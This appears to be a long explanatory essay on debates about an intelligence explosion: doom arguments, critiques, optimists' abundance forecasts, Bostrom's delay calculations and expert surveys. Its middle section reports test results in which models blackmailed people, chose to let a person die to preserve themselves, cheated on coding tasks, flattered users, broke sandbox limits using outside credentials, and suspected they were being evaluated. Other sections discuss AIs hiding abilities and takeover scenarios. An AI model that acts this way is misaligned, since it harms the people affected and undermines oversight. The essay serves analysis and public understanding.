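A model's goal could be unpredictable without being bad, so Yudkowsky and Soares need something like a counting argument to conclude that it will almost certainly be bad. The argument is that a great many goals would make a model perform well in training, but only a few of them are good for people, so the model will almost certainly have a bad one. AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith used a similar argument in a report on whether AIs might fake good behavior while pursuing hidden goals. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting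 arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that machine learning can't work at all.

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using 1,000 labeled pictures, and researchers test it on ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to label the ten new pictures, all consistent with the original 1,000 labels, and only one is completely right. If every way were equally likely, the network would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Good networks do it routinely, because training strongly favors some solutions over others.

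So we can't conclude much from counting the possible goals without knowing which ones training favors. That removes the argument for near-certainty, but it does not show that training favors good goals. The labels in the cats and dogs example are correct, but people rating an AI's answers sometimes reward ones that merely look good. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2022 that a model could learn the raters' mistakes along with their wishes. Christiano agrees that this is a serious problem, and he thinks a model is more likely to learn to predict the process that produces its scores than to learn to be nice in general.

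Christiano's main complaint is that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but then makes assertions much stronger than his arguments can support. He also thinks MIRI's failure to describe an agent that accepts shutdown is weak evidence, because MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established sciences solve routinely. Amodei made a similar criticism in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that pessimists of this kind mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof.

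Yudkowsky expected some of his analysis to be wrong, but this did not reassure him. When engineers misunderstand rockets, he wrote, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected rather than going exactly where they wanted on half the fuel. The comparison gives companies a good reason not to rely on luck. But using it to argue that everyone will almost certainly die assumes what he needs to show, which is that a trained mind, like a rocket, has very few ways to turn out well.

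### What tests of recent models show

The reviewers from Mechanize complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence from real AI systems. The most they found was a list in the book's online material. In its examples, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in tests, and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario invented by Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok became antisemitic, ChatGPT began flattering its users after an update, and chatbots drove some people into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what one would expect if AI models had alien drives.

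Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human vices, and rare. One reader of the review replied that it hardly matters whether the drives are alien, because people want different things too, and a selfish person with superhuman abilities would also be very dangerous.

The reviewers' larger charge is that no evidence could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares count a model's bad behavior as support, but attribute good behavior to training that makes models seem friendly. The reviewers compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office means to poison everyone. The comparison leaves out the training, since nobody rewarded the coworker thousands of times for appearing generous. But the charge is partly fair. If Yudkowsky and Soares expect models to seem friendly whatever their real goals are, they can't treat bad behavior in today's models as strong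 support unless good behavior would have counted against their theory.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, provide some evidence for each side. Anthropic placed the model in a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, that it had deliberately weakened so that a model could get out. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, released in June, and 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

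The result for Mythos 5 supports the premise that training can produce behavior nobody intended, even at a company that takes safety seriously. But using a stray password is very different from wanting to kill everyone. The later result supports the reviewers' view that companies find and correct faults, in this case within about five months. It doesn't show whether Anthropic changed the model's aims or only taught it how to behave in situations like these.

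The model may also have known that it was being tested. In a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). To find out whether a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, researchers need cases in which it suspects nothing, and this model would give them only about 4 percent. Anthropic itself says that the model's suspicion makes its behavior in the real world harder to predict.

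A model can suspect that a scenario is artificial and still act as it would anywhere else. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, but it broke the sandbox's limits about as often as Opus 5.5 did. If suspicion were the main reason the rate was low, one might expect a larger difference between them. The comparison is weak because the two models differ in other ways. For now, the tests show that Anthropic can greatly reduce one kind of bad behavior, but it remains unclear what a much more capable model would do if it were sure nobody was watching.

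### Whether people would lose

In 2022 Yudkowsky described one way a superintelligence could kill everyone. It would email DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pay or persuade someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture would form tiny machines that build better ones, which would copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone within the same second. He meant this as a minimum, because a real superintelligence could probably think of something better. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, devotes one of its three parts to a story about a fictional AI called Sable.

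Few of these critics think people would win such a fight. Christiano agrees that if incredibly powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping control. But he doubts that the world will ever face such a system unprepared. He expects that before any AI can build the machines in Yudkowsky's story, slightly weaker AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have made human science and defenses far more advanced. He also thinks an AI that hid its abilities until it was ready would have trouble surviving training, because developers keep the models that do impressive things.

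Yudkowsky still thinks, as he did when he debated Hanson, that AIs would make deals with one another and leave people out, because superintelligences could check one another's promises by reading one another's code, which people could not do. Christiano expects early AIs to be too messy for even other AIs to check this way. He also thinks safety does not have to depend on AIs' loyalty, because developers can train one AI to find flaws in another's proposals and reward it for each real one. This works only as long as people can tell real flaws from invented ones.

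### Whether there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bostrom, think people will get only one chance. They say the central difficulty is the gap between "before," when engineers can still test and correct an AI, and "after," when their ideas have to work. Soares compares this to Newton's mechanics, which passed every test for two centuries and still failed at very high energies. Physicists could learn from that failure because it did not kill them.

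Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp gap between powerless AIs and ones that could take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere between those extremes, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle ground, where people can notice problems and fix them. Engineers made cars and planes safer this way, and OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Barnett and colleagues add that if people used genetic engineering to make each generation smarter, nobody would say they had only one try at making the process safe.

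Each generation of people takes about 25 years to grow up, though, so five generations of enhanced humans would give researchers more than a century to study the results. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months, and an intelligence explosion would shorten the interval further. The reviewers' answer therefore depends on progress staying slow enough for people to learn something from each generation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a slow rise might not help. They compare it to people raising dragons as slaves, where it would make little difference how fast the dragons grew because the adults would join together and roast their owners. That may be so if the young dragons already want to roast people and hide it well, but a slow rise gives people more time to find out.

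Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right at the first attempt that could kill everyone, but thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they can learn nothing useful before then, which Christiano rejects. He argues that researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, including an AI that pretends to be aligned. Yudkowsky had argued that about half the problems would appear only after this kind of deception did. Christiano answers that anyone who solves deception can go on to study the rest, and that anyone who fails to solve it is doomed anyway. He also expects companies to keep training their models as capabilities gradually increase, so that no system would have to stay well behaved through one enormous jump in capability.

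A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be partly right. Progress might be gradual and predictable until an AI can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence unless people interrupt it. The outcome would then depend on whether companies can stop at a system that is good enough to help with alignment but not yet much more competent than people.

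Christiano thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to speed up alignment research enormously. Yudkowsky objects that people could not tell whether the AI's solutions were any good. Christiano answers that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. This is true of most engineering, where a bad design eventually breaks, but less clearly true of alignment, where a false solution could look perfect until the AI had the power to act. Christiano also points out that companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market will not force them to solve it. An AI that speeds up both AI research and alignment research could therefore leave alignment further behind.

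### The dispute over "doomerism"

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and criticized people who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Barnett and colleagues also compared the book to theology, because it offers a theory about nonexistent, all-powerful beings and a choice between salvation and extinction.

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears had made a milder version of the complaint in 2022. Ladish (2022) accepted the goal of raising the odds of survival but found Yudkowsky's slogan depressing and doubted that it would help him pursue that goal. The title of his post, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, refers to card games, where an "out" is a card that would save a losing player, who should play so as to win if it comes. Another reader objected that nobody fights as hard for dignity as for a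 future they want. Others found Yudkowsky's post motivating, including one who wrote that it had finally persuaded them to work on alignment because they could no longer assume that experts would take care of it.

Pessimism about AI could be self-fulfilling if it led talented researchers to give up, or convinced companies that a race was unavoidable and that they might as well win it. Yudkowsky told his readers not to give up, but he suggested little that they could do. He wrote that the problem was not mainly one of getting people to listen, and that nobody could simply decide not to build AGI when the chips and the knowledge were everywhere. A reader could reasonably have found that fatalistic.

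Yudkowsky's recommendations changed within a year. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for an international agreement to shut down large AI training runs, and said governments should be willing to destroy a data center that violated it. Around the same time, in *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* (2023), an interviewer asked him about a MIRI executive's statement, "We've given up hope, but not the fight." By January 2024 MIRI saw "a glimmer of hope," because ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much more willing to discuss extinction. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated that MIRI's new objective was to convince major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

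The book continues this campaign, and its website includes a draft treaty. Its title is a conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares want people to make sure nobody builds superintelligence, so the charge of fatalism does not fit what they now propose. Amodei could still say that a worldwide halt is so unlikely that demanding one amounts to giving up. But in September 2026 he called for legal speed limits, which would also need governments to find and monitor the computers that train AI.

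The pessimists' forecast has already changed MIRI's priorities, and the change could turn out badly. Duleba writes that MIRI now puts policy, communications and governance research ahead of technical alignment work. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, little is lost by this, and a treaty might save everyone. If it is merely difficult and governments refuse to stop, alignment research will have lost some of the people who had worked on it longest. Belrose and Pope's optimism carries a similar risk. A reader of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) quoted Pope's advice as "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions" and asked what would happen if somebody did.

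## The case for expecting abundance, 2023 to 2026

Besides arguing that disaster is not certain, optimists argue that an intelligence explosion would be worth having because a fast transition could improve health and increase wealth. Dario Amodei gave the most detailed version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which describes how the world might look if everything went right.

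### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei assumes that somebody has built "powerful AI," which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The company that trained it could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how quickly it would change the world.

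Amodei rejects both the view that the AI geniuses would solve every scientific problem within seconds or days and the view that they would add very little because science has to wait for data and for society. More intelligence does little for a laboratory waiting for cells to grow, just as more pilots do nothing for an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei lists five things that can hold intelligence back.

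| Limit | Example | How AI might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another. | New laboratory methods could replace some experiments on live animals. |
| Missing data | Physicists have many theories and too few results from particle accelerators to choose between them. | AI could help people build a bigger accelerator sooner. |
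| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead. | Hardly at all |
| Human institutions | Laws, habits and governments slow the use of inventions that work. | AI could help to improve the system of clinical trials. |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light. | Not at all |

Amodei thinks powerful AI would still greatly speed up biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. And since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could pursue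 many at once. He concludes that powerful AI could make them ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century."

The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks. The idea was available for 25 years, but bacteria have thousands of other peculiarities that led to nothing, and this one stands out only in hindsight. A very intelligent AI might have spotted it at once, or might have had to test many dead ends first.

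Amodei expects the compressed century to bring reliable prevention or treatment for nearly all infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He bases some of this on existing trends. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. A century at that pace would cut them by about 87 percent, so his cancer forecast is only somewhat bolder than the trend. Past trends give much weaker support for his lifespan forecast. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but, as he acknowledges, mostly because fewer children died. Reaching 150 would require slowing aging, and a trial of a drug for that could take decades unless researchers found early signs in the body that it was working.

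The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Dario Amodei's essay but expected slower progress. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he wrote that human imperfections and existing laws and institutions would hold AI back more than Amodei thinks.

Even Amodei, who is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, is "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. But a limit on the speed of biology does not limit how fast AI can improve. Amodei expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, and argues only that the extra intelligence would help the other sciences less and less. An intelligence explosion could therefore be over inside the data centers, where pessimists' main worries lie, before the first new drug had finished its trials.

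### Proofs, proteins and patients

Results from 2026 suggest which limits matter most. AI advanced fastest in mathematics. In November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The same month, OpenAI settled how many steps a computer needs for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. For n data points, the familiar method takes about n log n steps. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that, in the standard model of such calculations, the number needed is about n times the square root of log n. A computer has checked the proof, so verifying it required no physical experiments.

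OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which is usually done by specialized biology models. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). Designs have to be tested in a laboratory, but a laboratory can test many at once, which makes the 89 percent failure rate less of a handicap. If every design had an independent 11 percent chance of binding, a batch of 20 would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But binding is only an early step toward a medicine, which must also reach the right part of the body, work there and not harm the patient.

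Drugs found with AI must still be tested in people. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is the large final test before a company asks for approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), the company called it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

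Amodei responds to examples like this by arguing that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked very well, and he allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that good. One trial of a drug found with much weaker AI can't show whether he is right about future drugs, but it does show that a drug discovered with AI today still goes through the same process as every other drug.

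In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse argue more broadly that the slowest fields do not set the overall pace of progress. They think a century's worth of progress could happen in a decade, even with none in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced fast enough. That may be true of technology as a whole, but the benefits that optimists emphasize most, cures and longer lives, depend heavily on the slow fields. An explosion could cause some harms years before it produced most of its cures, because finding a flaw in a bank's software, for example, does not require a clinical trial.

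### What the optimists assume about control

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the change will feel gradual to the people who live through it. "The takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He described the use of AI tools in AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement," and suggested that researchers might eventually do a decade's work in a year or even a month. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, a forecast similar to Musk's. Companies would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots and chips. The cost of intelligence would fall to near the cost of electricity.

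Altman argues that people will cope because exponential progress always seems vertical when they look ahead and flat when they look back. That is true of any exponential curve, however fast it grows. Governments have a chance of keeping up with something that doubles every 20 years, but not with something that doubles every week.

Altman wants developers to solve the alignment problem first, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI does what people collectively want in the long run, and then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. He trusts society to learn from its mistakes along the way. His optimism therefore depends on developers solving alignment in time and on people surviving every mistake. He also says that the takeoff is already under way, which leaves little time for the first step. Anthropic's newest model still broke the limits of its sandbox in some tests,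 which falls short of a robust guarantee. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that he was reassuring readers when the default outcome was very clearly not fine. Fortune (2026) quoted Altman in July as saying that he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligence for the first time in more than a decade.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees no alignment problem. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that people control AI as they control any other technology. He called the idea that it might decide to kill everyone a "category error" because AI is not a living being that evolved to fight for survival. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) adds that he likened such fears to superstition. He went further that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*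 (2023), where he claimed that slowing AI costs lives and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder." Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was calling for a slowdown of AI in medicine and asked about the lives that AI might end.

Andreessen is right that AI did not evolve to survive, but instrumental convergence does not require evolution. A chess program has no instinct for self-preservation, yet it defends its king because it cannot win without it. A system that pursues any goal in the real world could have the same kind of reason to protect itself. Andreessen's case for speed therefore rests on a claim about what AI is, and if that claim is wrong, he has no fallback argument. Amodei claims less, because he simply assumes in his essay that the AI is aligned, and says that if it is not, "we're back to talking about risks." He has since spent much of his time on those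 risks, and by September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace.

### The cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread fear of superintelligence, makes a more careful argument about lives lost to delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and he replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have.

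His simplest calculation counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old is today. The yearly risk of death would then be about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching now adds to people's expected years of life when

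(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

People alive today would expect to live longer at any risk below about 97 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, they would expect 1,120 more years on average instead of 40.

The answer depends on how many years of life the AI adds. The table compares Bostrom's 1,400 years with two smaller gains. Amodei forecasts a lifespan of 150, which would give the average person about 120 more years. Bostrom's cautious case gives 60, which might apply if AI improved medicine without stopping aging.

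| Chance that the launch kills everyone | Expected years if success means 1,400 | If success means 120 | If success means 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,260 | 108 | 54 |
| 20% | 1,120 | 96 | 48 |
| 50% | 700 | 60 | 30 |
| 80% | 280 | 24 | 12 |
| Risk at which launching only equals the 40 years people already have | 97% | 67% | 33% |

Expected years are also a poor measure of what people want. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their expected years unchanged. Many people also care less about distant years. If each year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk in the 1,400-year case falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

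People could also wait for a safer launch. If the risk is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 18 percent, which adds two percentage points to everyone's chance of surviving the launch. But Bostrom turns the 40-year average into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so 2.5 percent of people die during the wait. Four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is also two points. The gain and loss cancel out over the full year, and his best waiting time is about eight months. At the same rate of safety progress, he would launch immediately if the risk were 5 percent, wait about nine years if it were 50 percent, and wait nearly 16 years if it were 99 percent.

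The constant death rate matters a great deal here. The actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people, because most people are young and far from death. With that figure, a year's delay deprives about 50 million people of the long lives they would otherwise have had, but saves 166 million lives on average by making the launch safer. The delay is then clearly worthwhile, and the same reasoning favors waiting roughly a decade instead of eight months. Bostrom's general point still holds, because further waiting eventually kills more people than it saves, though this happens much later.

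Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before releasing it, because researchers would learn much more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors. Jack Clark stressed the same point when he summarized Bostrom's paper in *Import AI 445* (2026). Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret military programs, or let companies accumulate better chips and algorithms so that AI advanced in one dangerous jump when the pause ended. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young, since an 85-year-old will probably not live through a ten-year delay and a 20-year-old almost certainly will.

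All of this leaves out people who have not yet been born. Suppose that a trillion people will be born if humanity survives, which would take less than 8,000 years at today's birth rate. A year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would then save 100 million future lives on average, more than the 62 million people who die in that year. By this reasoning even a very long delay can be right, as Bostrom himself showed in 2003. Further delay would stop being worthwhile once it reduced the danger from AI by less than it increased the danger from other causes, such as engineered plagues or nuclear war.

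Olle Häggström, who wants to halt the race, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other readers objected that living people care whether humanity continues, so a calculation that ignores this is not really about their interests. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the restriction to existing people as his final view, but wanted to work out what follows from it. He also says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but the surgery comparison reaches people who will never see the qualification. Unlike people developing AI, a surgery patient risks only their own life, and has usually agreed to the risk.

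### Hard problems that alignment would not solve

Amodei, Altman and Bostrom all treat alignment as the main obstacle to abundance. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this "all or nothing" view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that the transition could go badly even if a superintelligence did exactly what its owners wanted.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the supply of chips to run models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together these let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent. Once AI did as much research as people, even fivefold growth each year would multiply the total effort about 10 million times in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse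 calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need an increase of only about 600 times, but they raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The large remaining margin helps only where thinking can substitute for equipment and time, and a thousand times as many drug ideas, for example, would not make patients respond to treatment any sooner.

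To show what such speed would mean for governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide in 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course. People would not think any faster in such a decade, and parliaments would still meet on the old schedule.

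MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many problems to arrive in quick succession, including new biological weapons and swarms of armed drones. A small group that controlled a superintelligence could use it to seize power. Countries might race to claim resources in space, and people would have to decide whether digital minds have rights. An aligned AI could give good advice on many of these problems, but some would arise before anyone had such an AI, and others can be solved only in advance. Rival countries may agree to share power while neither knows who will win, but the winner has much less reason to agree afterward. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to act now, for example by spreading data centers among several democratic countries and drafting rules for digital minds and for property in space.

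Bostrom's calculations about delay assume that a successful launch benefits everyone alive. If a few people controlled the AI and kept most of the benefits, the average person might gain far less than 1,400 years, which would lower the acceptable risk. Time spent only on alignment would not make that outcome less likely.

### Replacement as a good outcome

A few well-known researchers would be optimistic even if humans lost control or did not survive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected them to outgrow their makers and thought people should help them and then step aside. Schmidhuber, who sees civilization as one step toward greater complexity, is also content for AIs to inherit the galaxy.

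Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that more intelligent beings will inevitably succeed humanity. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single government that could forbid their development, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level. He added that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could think of these successors as their children and be proud of them.

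Each step of Sutton's argument is plausible, though a treaty or successful alignment could interrupt the sequence. But the argument supports only a prediction, and an inevitable outcome can still be harmful, just as murder is harmful even though everyone eventually dies. The comparison with children is also incomplete. Children usually outlive their parents without killing them, and parents pass on much of what they care about by raising them. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would inherit the world without valuing anything that people value in it. It might not even be conscious. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book of a civilization full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

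Supporters can answer that some AI successors would deserve the future, because they could turn out to be conscious, kind and much happier than people. If so, the future would still contain good lives after human extinction, and the trillion unborn lives would be a weaker reason to wait. But people would need to know beforehand that they were building that kind of successor, and that would take much the same control over an AI's goals as alignment does. The 8.3 billion people already alive would also still have a good reason to object.

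## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found, 2016 to 2026

The arguments for abundance and for disaster come from a small number of writers. Since 2016, several research groups have asked larger groups of experts whether an intelligence explosion is likely and how it would end. Most of these experts think a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but many also see a real chance of human extinction.

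### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, put nearly the same questions to machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Each person answered only a random selection of the questions, so most results rest on a few hundred replies. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

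For the questions about an explosion, respondents were asked to suppose that someone had built "high-level machine intelligence," meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues then presented the argument that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development," the resulting loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. They asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The median answer in all three waves was about an even chance, 41 to 60 percent.

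Fewer respondents expected a sudden leap. The median respondent gave explosive progress a 20 percent chance within two years of high-level machine intelligence and an 80 percent chance within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10 percent after two years and 60 percent after thirty. The 10 percent figure comes closest to the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky fears. These medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, but the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between the last two waves. ChatGPT came out between those waves, and it seems to have changed researchers' views about when such machines would arrive more than their views about what would follow.

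Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to divide 100 percent probability among possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least that much. For the next five years, 35 percent of respondents preferred slower AI progress, 38 percent faster progress and 27 percent the current pace.

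### How the wording changes the answers

To test the extinction estimates, Grace and colleagues gave three versions of the question to different people. The first concerned the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems," and the third added a 100-year deadline to the first.

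| Version of the question, 2023 | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. More surprisingly, the number in the second row is higher than the number in the first. It should not be, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction (people could also use it to make weapons, for example). The same thing happened in 2022. The likely reason is that naming a specific danger makes it easier to imagine.

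The deadline made little difference to the answers. Either respondents expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they chose a small round number without thinking much about dates. The second explanation fits their other answers better. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2116.

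Wording can matter far more for the general public. In a test that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the risk of extinction as a percentage had a median of 5 percent. People who gave it as a "1 in X" chance, after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, had a median of 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) notes that the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers' answers would shift as much, because researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, but they did not run the test on researchers.

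### Who chose to answer

About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied to its 2023 survey, which Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) reports. One reader of the paper objected that people who see little danger may never have opened the survey. Among respondents, 38 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. The true share among all the researchers contacted could in principle be anywhere from about 6 percent, if every nonrespondent disagreed, to about 91 percent, if every nonrespondent agreed.

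AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part in its survey and kept the invitations vague, so people could not easily decide whether to reply based on their views about extinction. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates. Senior researchers were an exception. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person contacted.

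A much stronger case of self-selection comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the event, at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the first row of the table. Their mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the AI researchers. People who attend an event about AI existential risk are more worried about it than people who are emailed a survey, although the Harvard question also differed slightly and was asked more than two years later.

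Publishing in machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on existential risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Pessimists can take this as a sign that researchers underestimate the risk, while doubters can reply that the people who know the concepts are mostly those who were already worried.

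### A tournament that changed few minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people could reach agreement through debate. It included 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Participants made forecasts, worked in teams and wrote explanations. Because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, the institute paid them for persuading others and for predicting what others would say.

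In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The institute counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the two groups should have been able to converge, since the experts had the knowledge and the superforecasters had the skill at prediction.

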